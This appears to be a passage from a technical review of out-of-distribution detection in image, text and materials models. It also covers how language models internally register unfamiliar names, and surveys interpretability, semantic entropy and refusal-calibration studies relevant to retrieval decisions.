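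A test can also be wrong because the "unfamiliar" class was in the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a detector for scanned documents that had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The test treated memos as OOD, but the network had trained on memos, and the detector had used them as examples of familiar documents. The detector therefore rated memos as more familiar than held-out documents from the other classes. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained, the same detector reached 0.911 on memos.

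The leak produces a recognisable pattern. A simple classifier given the correct answers can separate the leaked class from the others almost perfectly, because the network learned to separate them, while detectors given only familiar data do badly. In experiments with deliberate leaks, this pattern appeared in 18 of 20 contaminated tests and 1 of 32 clean ones. An audit of 24 standard pairs of datasets flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, which the paper describes as hard rather than contaminated. The mistake is severe when it happens, but there is no sign that it is common in the standard image benchmarks.

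### Why Mahalanobis scores come out both worst and best

In Dietterich and Guyer's experiments, the Mahalanobis distance was sometimes no better than chance. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, however, some version of it had the lowest FPR@95 on six of eight networks. The detailed results from Rozumnyi's group largely explain this contradiction. They are given here as FPR@95 in per cent, on which a random score would get 95%.

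| Network | Maximum softmax | Plain Mahalanobis | Normalised | Normalised and relative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 85.8 | 91.0 | 82.3 | 80.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.3 | 69.2 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| EVA02-L | 70.5 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2 | 93.0 | 74.8 | 64.4 |

Much of the difference comes from which version of the distance is used. On DINOv3-7B, the plain distance is close to useless, but normalising the features and subtracting what all images share gives the lowest error that any of the eight classifiers achieved. Someone who tested only the plain distance on this network would reach the opposite conclusion about the method.

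Performance also depends on the network. Without normalisation, the FPR@95 is 91.0% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and 66.7% for EVA02-L, which was first trained on a much larger collection. Dietterich and Guyer mostly used small networks trained on 6 to 20 classes. Such training does little to separate new kinds of object from known ones, and distance-based detectors rely on that separation.

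Even the best Mahalanobis score on EVA02-L accepts 65% of the unfamiliar images, and the maximum softmax probability is only 5.5 points behind. Both sets of results are compatible with a method that can use good features but gets worse than most when the features are poor or badly scaled.

### Text classifiers and materials

Text classifiers show similar failures. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. On pairs based on image captions, four scores computed from its logits had an FPR@95 between 95.0% and 95.7%, about the same as a random score. On pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, their FPR@95 ranged from 82.6% to 88.4%.

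The caption pairs use the same three labels, so they are a covariate shift, and a model that still answers them correctly does not need to flag them. The caption result is therefore less damning than it looks. Balachandran provides a clearer example of semantic shift, using a classifier of newsgroup posts trained without the group about Macintosh hardware. The detectors' AUROCs for posts from that group ranged from 0.51 to 0.60. A linear classifier given labels for which posts were new reached 0.882, so the network's response contained some evidence that the detectors missed.

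Both of these models choose from a fixed list of labels. Models that write free text raise further problems, which the next section covers.

Detection was worst in materials science. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) studied networks that predict a number, such as refractive index or stiffness, from a crystal's structure. Laboratories use such predictions to decide which materials to simulate or make, and they are usually looking for materials unlike the known ones. The benchmark withholds one group at a time from training, such as all nitrides or all crystals with cubic symmetry, and tests whether 15 detectors can identify it as unfamiliar. Five properties, four network designs and 15 groupings gave 264 usable combinations.

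The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.531. To find out whether the features distinguished familiar examples from withheld ones, Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on examples labelled as one or the other. It averaged only 0.543, but its performance varied by property. For refractive index and one measure of stiffness, the classifier averaged 0.60 and came close to 1 on some groupings, while the detectors averaged about 0.52. For the other three properties, it performed at chance. Yu and colleagues suggest that refractive index depends on which elements are present, so keeping that information helps the network predict it. A network that predicts resistance to compression may need only coarser quantities such as density, and may discard the details that would identify a nitride.

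In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network's predictions were at least as accurate for the withheld materials as for the familiar ones. In the other 153, detection improved as the network's errors on the withheld group grew, though not enough to make the detectors good. For the best detector, AUROC was about 0.18 higher when the error was twice as large.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

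Better formulas might fix some of these failures. Li's group argues that they cannot fix the main one, because a classifier trained only on familiar classes does not contain the answer that a detector needs. The argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier for features that separate the known classes from one another. It does not reward features that separate those classes from everything else.
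2. A detector built on this classifier can measure how unusual an input's features are, or how uncertain its label is.
3. Neither measure is the same as membership of the training distribution. An unfamiliar object can produce ordinary features and a confident label, and a familiar one can produce unusual features or an uncertain label.
4. If a familiar and an unfamiliar input have the same features, every score computed from those features is the same for both. Changing the formula cannot separate them.

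The last step is true. The first two describe standard practice, and they fit well with Dietterich and Guyer's account, in which detectors mostly respond to missing features. The disagreement is over how often the third step applies, since a detector can still work despite a few coincidences.

In a small experiment, the group trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, because the training had not required the network to distinguish the two. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

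For networks trained on all of ImageNet, the group used an *oracle*, a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images and tested on new examples of each. No real detector has this information, so the oracle gives a rough upper limit on detector performance. It still made errors on difficult test sets. The group calls these errors irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might extract more from the same features. In the materials study, though, a non-linear version gave nearly the same results as a linear one.

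Actual detectors fell well short of the oracle, and the paper attributes much of the gap to irrelevant features. Using the OOD images to choose the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer cannot choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. Knowledge of what lay outside the known classes was also missing in the Denison barb case.

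Uncertainty about the label is an unreliable sign that an image is OOD, for two reasons. First, many ImageNet photographs contain several known objects, so the network is unsure which one to name. The scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Second, networks were confidently wrong about many unfamiliar images. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the maximum logit, the energy score and the entropy all averaged above 60%.

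Results vary widely around these averages. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum softmax probability had an FPR@95 of 83.2% with a small ResNet-18 and 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 network. One of the other two datasets is a collection of textures. Cleaning it roughly halved the measured error in Rozumnyi's study, so some of the results counted as errors on it may have been correct.

### Tests of the usual remedies

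Li's group also tested the main proposals for improving detectors. Combining features with logits, as ViM does, helped with textures but gave no consistent benefit on the other two datasets. Two images with the same features also have the same logits, so adding logits doesn't help tell them apart.

Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about a collection of irrelevant images, improved the detection of most new classes in a test on CIFAR-10. It did not help with handwritten digits, probably because they looked too different from the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed, because the network had learned to be unsure about a broad range of images. That loss could outweigh the gain in a system that receives more altered images of familiar classes, such as blurred dogs, than images of unknown objects.

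How well a "none of these" class works depends just as heavily on the examples used to train it. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Bayesian methods and ensembles have been criticised for measuring uncertainty about the network's weights, which shrinks with more training data even though unfamiliar objects remain just as common. In an experiment with three classes, detection did get worse as the training set grew, but the experiment used an approximation that varies only the last layer and keeps the features fixed. Separately trained networks can learn different features, so their predictions for an aeroplane could still differ however much data about cats and dogs they were trained on. The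 result is therefore good evidence against that approximation but weaker evidence against ensembles of whole networks.

Models of probability density avoid the classifier but estimate only part of what is needed. If π is the share of inputs that are OOD, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input x is one of them:

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

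A density model trained on familiar data estimates only p(x | ID). The paper illustrates the consequence with familiar values spread normally around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, although −2 is almost certainly familiar, and its AUROC is 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, does better in this example because its density falls as values rise, and its AUROC of 0.921 is the best possible.

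The researchers found the same conflict with real images. A Gaussian model of ImageNet features got better at detecting images from ImageNet-OOD as they made it fit the familiar data less well. The Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, detected unfamiliar plants and animals fairly well but failed badly on textures, many of which it could reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

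Detection improved slowly with scale. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect, and the best real detector scored well below the oracle.

### What the argument leaves open

A detector can be useful even if it measures the wrong quantity, as long as that quantity usually changes along with the right one. With EVA02-L, the best detector caught about 83% of the images in NINCO and nearly 99% of those in a set of unfamiliar plants, while accepting 95% of familiar images. The objection from Li's group applies to these detectors and explains why they fail on a Denison barb, but someone who mainly needs to reject pictures of plants might reasonably use one anyway.

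The paper also acknowledges that training on many classes first is useful. This weakens the first step of the argument, because a network trained to distinguish thousands of kinds of object will have features for many things outside its final list of classes. The best FPR@95 on NINCO was 59.4% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, and at most 32% for each of the seven networks also trained on other data.

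Some of this improvement may come from training on the collection that supplies the test images. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21k, which many networks learn from before fine-tuning on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes. Li's group found that such networks were much better at detection on ImageNet-OOD, though their accuracy hardly changed. Rozumnyi's group found something similar. ViT-B/16, which learned from ImageNet-21k labels, had a best FPR@95 of 33.5% on ImageNet-OOD, compared with 38.4% for the far larger DINOv3-7B, which learned without labels. On NINCO, DINOv3-7B did better, with 18.1% compared with 24.2% for ViT-B/16. An operator can benefit from the same effect by training on things the system is likely to meet, but the benchmark score is then a weaker guide to how well the system detects things nobody anticipated.

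### What a flag is worth when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD, and its detector has an FPR@95 of 60%. The threshold accepts 95% of the 9,900 familiar inputs and flags the other 495. Of the 100 OOD inputs, it accepts 60 and flags 40.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| OOD | 40 | 60 | 100 |
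| All inputs | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 535 flags are correct, or 7.5%. The detector reduces the share of OOD inputs among those that the system answers from 1% to 0.63%, and someone has to deal with 535 flags to achieve this. In general, if π is the share of OOD inputs and c is the share of them that the detector catches, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

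A better detector does not help much at this threshold. Even if it caught all 100 OOD inputs, it would still raise 495 false alarms, and only 17% of its flags would be correct. To reduce false alarms, the operator would have to accept more of the familiar inputs. Accepting 99% of them cuts the false alarms to 99, but the detector will usually catch fewer of the OOD inputs. This is one reason to report results at 99%, as Han's group does for plankton, along with the usual 95%.

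ImageNet's validation set is a real example with nearly the same proportions. Without the ambiguous images, it contains 48,365 familiar images and the 655 unfamiliar ones that Rozumnyi's group found, so 1.3% are unfamiliar. EVA02-L with its best detector would flag about 2,418 of the familiar images and 229 of the unfamiliar ones, so only about 9% of the flagged images would be unfamiliar.

This calculation counts every flag on a familiar input as a false alarm, but the classifier might have mislabelled some of those inputs. If it would have mislabelled 250 of the 495, and success is redefined as preventing a wrong answer, then the same detector at the same threshold succeeds on 290 of its 535 flags, or 54%.

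For many systems, preventing wrong answers is a more sensible goal than detecting OOD inputs, and it can reverse the ranking of detectors. In Krumpl's study, the maximum softmax probability was far better than GRAM at spotting wrong answers on familiar images. The k-nearest-neighbour distance was also weak at this, with an AUROC of 63.2%, although it and GRAM both did well at OOD detection. OOD benchmarks penalise the softmax score for failing to separate likely mistakes from unfamiliar inputs, but this matters little to a system that declines to answer in both cases. A system does need to tell them apart if it responds to them differently, for example by sending unknown objects to a specialist and blurred photographs back to the user.

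In the materials study, detectors were also only modestly useful for choosing which predictions to discard. Yu's group measured how much error a laboratory would avoid by discarding those a detector ranked as most suspicious. On a scale where 0 matches discarding at random and 1 matches discarding the worst predictions first, the detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37.

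## How language models register unfamiliar names and questions

A language model can name a club, a position and a date of birth for a footballer it has no information about. It processes the question through dozens of layers before producing the first word of its answer. Several studies have found that activations in those layers differ between names a model can recall facts about and names it cannot.

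### Features for known and unknown names

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Every layer updates the list. A single number in it is hard to interpret because it usually plays a part in many unrelated computations. Researchers therefore break the list down with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that PLUS applied to image classifiers. Each of its units has its own direction, a vector as long as the list, and training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the original numbers with as few active units as possible. In a common version, unit j outputs

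$$a_j = \begin{cases} u_j & \text{if } u_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here u_j measures how well the list matches the unit's pattern, and θ_j is a threshold learned in training. With a threshold of 2, a match of 2.1 gives an output of 2.1, while a match of 1.9 gives 0, the same as no match at all. Researchers call these units *features*, but the word has a different meaning for image classifiers.

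Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for features that separate known from unknown names in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got every attribute wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that this sorting is rough because a model can guess an attribute correctly without having learned anything about the entity. But it tests what the model can recall instead of assuming that it can recall facts about every famous entity.

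They then recorded which features were active on the last token of each name. A feature's separation score is the share of known names on which it is active minus the share of unknown ones. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown names scores 0.85. To find features that work for more than one kind of entity, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four kinds and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. For unknown names, they reversed the subtraction and followed the same procedure.

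The best feature for detecting known entities fired on Michael Jordan, San Francisco, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The best feature for detecting unknown entities fired on "Michael Joordan", a city called Anthon, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Rare words alone cannot explain this, since every word in "20 Angry Men" is common. The unknown-entity features also fired more often on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff.

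In the smaller Gemma 2 model, which has 2 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that worked for all four kinds of entity were also concentrated in the middle layers. This fits how the model looks up a fact. Early layers combine the tokens of a name at its last token, and the model can hardly recognise "12 Angry Men" before it has combined the three words. Later layers then extract attributes from that last token and carry them to the end of the question.

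### Steering a model towards refusal

A feature could distinguish known from unknown names without affecting the answer. To test this, Ferrando's group *steered* the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction d to its activations x:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, it refused some. It refused nearly all of them when the researchers added the unknown-entity direction, and far fewer when they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in that direction. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly.

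Individual examples show larger changes. The unsteered model correctly said that LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio, but with the unknown-entity direction added, it said it could not provide personal details such as birthplaces. The unsteered model refused to say when a made-up player named Wilson Brown was born. After steering in the known-entity direction, it called him a professional baseball player and gave his date of birth as 1 August 1994. Ferrando and colleagues present these as illustrations. All 100 test questions were about unknown entities, so the count does not measure how often steering causes refusals about famous people.

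The steering was also very strong, since the added vector was about twice as long as the activations. The test therefore shows that the direction can control refusal, but not how much it contributes at its normal strength. Removing the direction gives better evidence of its normal contribution. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Adding the unknown-entity direction also interfered with recall. The parts of the model that extract attributes normally draw more on known names than on unknown ones, but with the direction added they drew less even on known names. The steered model may therefore have had trouble retrieving "Akron", in addition to being more inclined to refuse.

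The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, the version Google had not yet trained to act as a chatbot. The directions they found still affected refusals in the chat version, so Ferrando's group suggests that chat training used a distinction the base model had already learned.

### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how such features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a replacement model with 30 million features that approximates part of the original's computation, and used it to map which features raise or lower others for a given question. They then changed those features in the original model to see if the answer changed as the map predicted.

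Claude continued the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", which is reasonable because a sport nearly always follows those words. When asked the same thing as a chat question, Claude apologised and said that it could find no definitive record of him.

The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group, so it appears to be on by default for any chat question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group's activation, and also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. Claude answers when features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group.

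When the question is about Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses the refusal, so Claude declines to answer even though other features push towards naming a sport. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate the known-entity and known-answer features, which suppress the refusal, and Claude answers "Basketball". Strengthening the known-entity and known-answer features in the Batkin question made Claude name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening the known-answer features in the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

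The circuit fails when Claude recognises a name but cannot recall the fact in question. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, Claude refused to answer. It had also refused to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study.

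As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the "can't answer" signal starts at 4, recognizing the name subtracts from it, and Claude refuses if more than 2 remains.

| Question | Recognition | Remaining signal | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Batkin's sport | 0 | 4 | refuses |
| Michael Jordan's sport | 6 | 0 | "Basketball" |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | 3 | 1 | names the wrong paper |
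| A paper by Josh Batson | 0 | 4 | refuses |

The calculation includes no check of whether Claude can recall a paper, so in the third row recognising the name is enough to turn off the refusal. Claude then writes the most plausible title.

The circuit resembles Carpenter and Grossberg's 1986 network, in which an input excites the orienting subsystem and recognised features inhibit it. It also seems to fit the Familiarity Hypothesis, Dietterich and Guyer's argument that an image classifier's score falls because familiar features are missing. Claude has features that become more active for an unfamiliar name, but this seems to happen because nothing has suppressed them, so the signal still depends on an absence of recognition.

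The circuit is only part of the explanation. According to the map, strengthening the unfamiliar-name features should have made Claude refuse the Michael Jordan question, but it did not. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they try, and that the cases they published are successes.

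### Concentrated and scattered activity in Bielik

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested how reliably such signals separate familiar from unfamiliar names across a large set, and whether models act on them. The study used four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Each model received 504 questions about athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure names and 42 invented names in each category. A typical prompt was a request, in Polish, to say in one sentence who a person was.

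Brzezinka measured how widely activity was spread over a layer's neurons at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. If neuron i has activation a_i, then

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The *inverse participation ratio* (IPR) is high when a few neurons account for most of the activity, and the entropy H is high when the activity is widely spread. Four neurons with activations of (3, 1, 0, 0) have shares of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0 of the total squared activation, which gives an IPR of 0.82. Activations of (1, 1, 1, 1) give 0.25. Multiplying every activation by ten changes neither measure, so both depend on how the activity is distributed and not on its overall strength. Recalling something familiar was expected to produce concentrated activity.

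The better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00 for every model and category. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.99–1.00. For athletes, Brzezinka also had each model answer every question five times, and another language model graded the answers about famous athletes. The strict standard required all five answers about an athlete to be fully correct. The lenient standard also required all five to pass but allowed omissions and cut-off sentences.

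| Bielik model | Famous or invented, AUROC | Athletes correct, strict | Athletes correct, lenient | Refusals in 630 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 0.946 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 0 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.984 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 0.957 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 0 |
| 11 billion | 0.972 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 2 |

Even the smallest model's activations distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but the model never produced five fully correct answers about a famous athlete. Although two-thirds of the 2,520 answers were about obscure or invented athletes, the models refused only twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals.

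The AUROCs in the table are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best layer and measure for each model. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the selection, the 95th percentile of the AUROCs was 0.70 to 0.72, well above the chance level of 0.5 but far below the real figures. Choosing the layer on half the athletes and testing on the other half still gave AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.97.

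The measures separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, at 0.97–1.00, which is strong evidence that they respond to familiarity and not just to the spelling of invented names. They separated obscure athletes from invented ones less well, at 0.70–0.82. A system could therefore use the signal to decide that a name needs looking up, but not whether the person exists.

The wording of a question also affects detection. A linear classifier trained on city questions, which in Polish begin with "what" instead of "who", had an AUROC as low as 0.64 on questions about people. Using the same wording for both removed most of the problem, although classifiers trained on cities still transferred less well. Operators should therefore test a detector on the forms of question that users ask.

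### Familiarity and reliability

*Familiarity* is whether a model recognises the subject of a question. *Reliability* is how likely its answer to that question is to be correct. A model can recognise Robert Lewandowski, Poland's best-known footballer, and still wrongly say that he won a world championship. It can also answer correctly about an unfamiliar subject, for example by inferring from the spelling of a village's name that the village is in Poland.

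Brzezinka tested reliability by separating the famous athletes a model described correctly from those it described falsely. In comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group, the better measure's AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.78, depending on the model and how many of the five answers had to be correct. A linear classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. The 0.93 came from the 11-billion-parameter model in a comparison with only nine falsely described athletes, and Brzezinka treats it as suggestive. With 42 athletes per model, the study could easily have missed a moderate signal.

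Ferrando's group found a weak signal of this kind in Gemma 2B, an earlier and smaller chat model. They excluded questions the model refused to answer and looked for a feature whose activity differed between correct and incorrect answers. The best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

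A familiarity signal therefore helps with the question about the nineteenth-century organ builder but not with the one about the mayor of Lyon, because the city is familiar.

### Whether questions about one subject point the same way

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, measure familiarity using a set of questions about one subject. They replace the identifying name in each question with a different one, run both versions through the model and subtract one set of activations from the other:

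$$\Delta v = h(\text{original question}) - h(\text{anonymised question})$$

The two versions share their grammar, so taking the difference between them should remove most of the grammar's effect and leave the effect of the name. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model has learned about the subject and scatter if it has not.

To measure this, the researchers divide the questions into ten batches, average the differences in each batch and scale every average to length 1. They then compute the mean squared distance over all pairs of these averages. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle φ, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos φ, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

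Peleg's group compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about authors whom other researchers had invented for a benchmark. Across ten models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the mean squared distance was 1.2 higher for the invented authors, and it was higher in every model. No model correctly answered any question about the invented authors. When they compared the original activations without subtracting anything, an entropy measure still separated the two sets of questions, but much less clearly.

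Part of the difference may come from how varied the questions are rather than from unfamiliar names. All the Harry Potter questions concern a single fictional world, while the others concern different authors, whose names could shift the activations in different directions even if the model recognised them all. A further test with *Star Wars* has the same limitation. A set of questions about several real, famous authors would be a better comparison.

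Both this result and the Bielik study show that internal activity differs sharply between very famous and non-existent subjects. Brzezinka's measures can score a single question, while the method of Peleg and colleagues needs a collection of questions about the same subject. Their method can therefore help a developer audit what a model has learned, but it would be difficult to use on one question from a user. Neither study tests the full range of subjects from obscure to well known, and many real questions are about subjects in the middle of that range.

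### Signals in the answer

Detectors based on activations need access to the model's internals, which many commercial models do not provide. Users of these models can often still see the probabilities of the output tokens, and can always ask for several answers.

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. A low probability may mean that the model has no clear answer or that the answer can be worded in many ways. Asked where someone was born, a model might write "Lyon" with a probability of 0.4, "Lyon, France" with 0.3 and "He was born in Lyon" with 0.25. No single wording reaches 0.5, although together they give Lyon a probability of 0.95.

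A simpler score is the entropy of the first token's distribution. It had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.83 in Brzezinka's comparison of famous and invented athletes, so it was less informative than the activations.

A user can also ask the model how confident it is. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models consistently overstated their confidence. For the larger models, agreement among repeated answers was a better guide to accuracy than stated confidence. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an entity, and it leaned towards "yes" for unknown entities. Strengthening the known-entity feature made "yes" even more likely.

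*Semantic entropy* measures agreement between repeated answers. A program samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing, usually by checking that each answer implies the other. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose that three of five answers give Lyon as a birthplace, one gives Dijon and one gives Metz. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is

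$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) = 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95 \text{ nats}$$

A *nat* is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If all five answers give Lyon, the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, even if their wording differs. If they give five different cities, the entropy is ln 5 = 1.61 nats, the maximum for five samples.

The entropy is also 0 if the man was born in Metz and all five answers say Lyon. The calculation uses only the answers, so it cannot tell whether the answer they agree on is correct. A model can repeat the same error when a false claim is common in its training data, or when one wrong answer is much more plausible than the rest. Claude's answer about Karpathy could be an example if Claude named the same famous paper every time. Taking 50 samples would not help, because each one comes from the same weights.

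Entropy can also be high when every answer is correct. If a user asks for any paper by a prolific author, five correct answers may name five different papers and produce the maximum entropy. Even "Who is this person?" has many correct answers that do not imply one another.

In the Bielik study, semantic entropy from five samples separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.71–0.83. For famous athletes, the average entropy fell from 0.91 in the smallest model to 0.26 in the largest. The larger models were correct more often, but they were also more consistent when their answers included an invented detail.

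Brzezinka concludes that semantic entropy identifies false answers better than the activation measures do, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. But the test of how well the activation measures separate correct from false answers covered only the 42 famous athletes, while the semantic-entropy test covered all 126. Nearly all the answers about the other 84 were presumably false, so a measure could do well on the second test just by detecting unfamiliar names.

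For the 11-billion model under the strict standard, 19 famous athletes count as correct, and 23 famous and 84 unfamiliar ones count as false. If a score separated the 19 from the 84 with an AUROC of 0.97 but did no better than chance on the 23, its overall AUROC would be

$$\frac{84 \times 0.97 + 23 \times 0.5}{107} = 0.87$$

Semantic entropy gave the same result, so the study does not show that it is better at catching false statements about familiar people.

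### How well models choose what to refuse

Refusals are useful when a model declines the questions it would get wrong. Pan's group measures this with the *Refusal Index*, the rank correlation between how likely a model is to refuse a question and how likely it is to get that question wrong. The index is 1 if the two likelihoods rank every question in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. Counting refusals would not measure whether a model refuses the right questions, since it could refuse at random.

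The test has two rounds. In the first round, the model may answer or refuse each question. In the second, the researchers repeat the questions it refused and require an answer, to see which it would have got wrong. Each question then falls into one of four groups. The following invented results are for two models that would each get 60 of 100 questions right if they had to answer them all.

| | Model A | Model B |
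| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused, would have been wrong | 27 | 12 |
| Refused, would have been right | 3 | 18 |
| Answered correctly | 57 | 42 |
| Answered wrongly | 13 | 28 |
| Refusal Index | about 0.9 | 0 |

Both models refuse 30 questions. Model B refuses 30% of the questions it would get right and 30% of those it would get wrong, so its refusals are unrelated to whether it would answer correctly.

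The four counts do not reveal the underlying probabilities, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation with a statistical model. It gives every question two hidden scores, drawn from normal distributions with correlation ρ. The model refuses if the first score exceeds one threshold and is wrong if the second exceeds another. The researchers find the ρ that best explains the four counts and convert it to a rank correlation:

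$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}$$

The study covered 16 models from 2024 and 2025. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, five open models scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on the index, averaging 0.48. Their refusals were informative but far from ideal, even though Wikipedia was probably in their training data.

Telling a model to be more cautious changed its refusal rate much more than it changed the index. Gemma 3 12B was a partial exception, as its index varied considerably with the instructions. Caution can still be worthwhile when errors are serious, but the model also refuses some questions it would have answered correctly.

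More accurate models were only slightly better at choosing what to refuse, with accuracy accounting for about a quarter of the variation in the index. The developer seemed to matter more. The Claude models had the highest indices, and most Qwen models did better than their accuracy predicted, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models did worse. Developers may differ because their training rewarded guessing to different degrees, but a few models from each is weak evidence about the cause. The rankings also varied between tests, with an agreement of 0.47 on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and random rankings score 0.25.

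Extra text in the prompt could make refusals less accurate. The average index was 0.24 in tests that included passages with contradictory information and 0.32 in tests that included passages without the answer. The researchers had to mix these questions with ordinary ones, because a question without a correct answer cannot be graded in the second round, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the passages. They are still a concern for any system that relies on a model to notice when a search has failed.

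Brzezinka's study also includes 2026 results for two models in Google's Gemma 4 family, which were asked the same Polish questions. The smaller model did not consistently refuse to describe any of the athletes. The larger one, with 12 billion parameters, refused in all five attempts for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones. The instruction to answer in one sentence therefore does not prevent refusals, and Bielik's near-total lack of refusals probably comes from its training. The larger Gemma model's seven refusals about famous athletes are not necessarily mistakes, because Brzezinka chose those athletes for their fame in Poland, and the model described only seven of the 42 correctly under the strict standard.

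## Deciding when to consult an outside source

A search can supply a fact that a language model lacks. It also takes time, and it can replace a right answer with a wrong one, for example if the passages it finds concern a different person with the same name. A *retrieval trigger* is the rule that determines whether a system searches or answers from its weights. An ideal trigger would weigh the expected gain from a search against the cost:

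$$\text{retrieve if } (a-p)\,V > c$$

Here p is the chance that the model answers correctly from its weights, a is the chance that it answers correctly with retrieval, V is the value of a correct answer, and c is the cost of the search in the same units as V. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) uses a rule of the same form.

### What a search is worth

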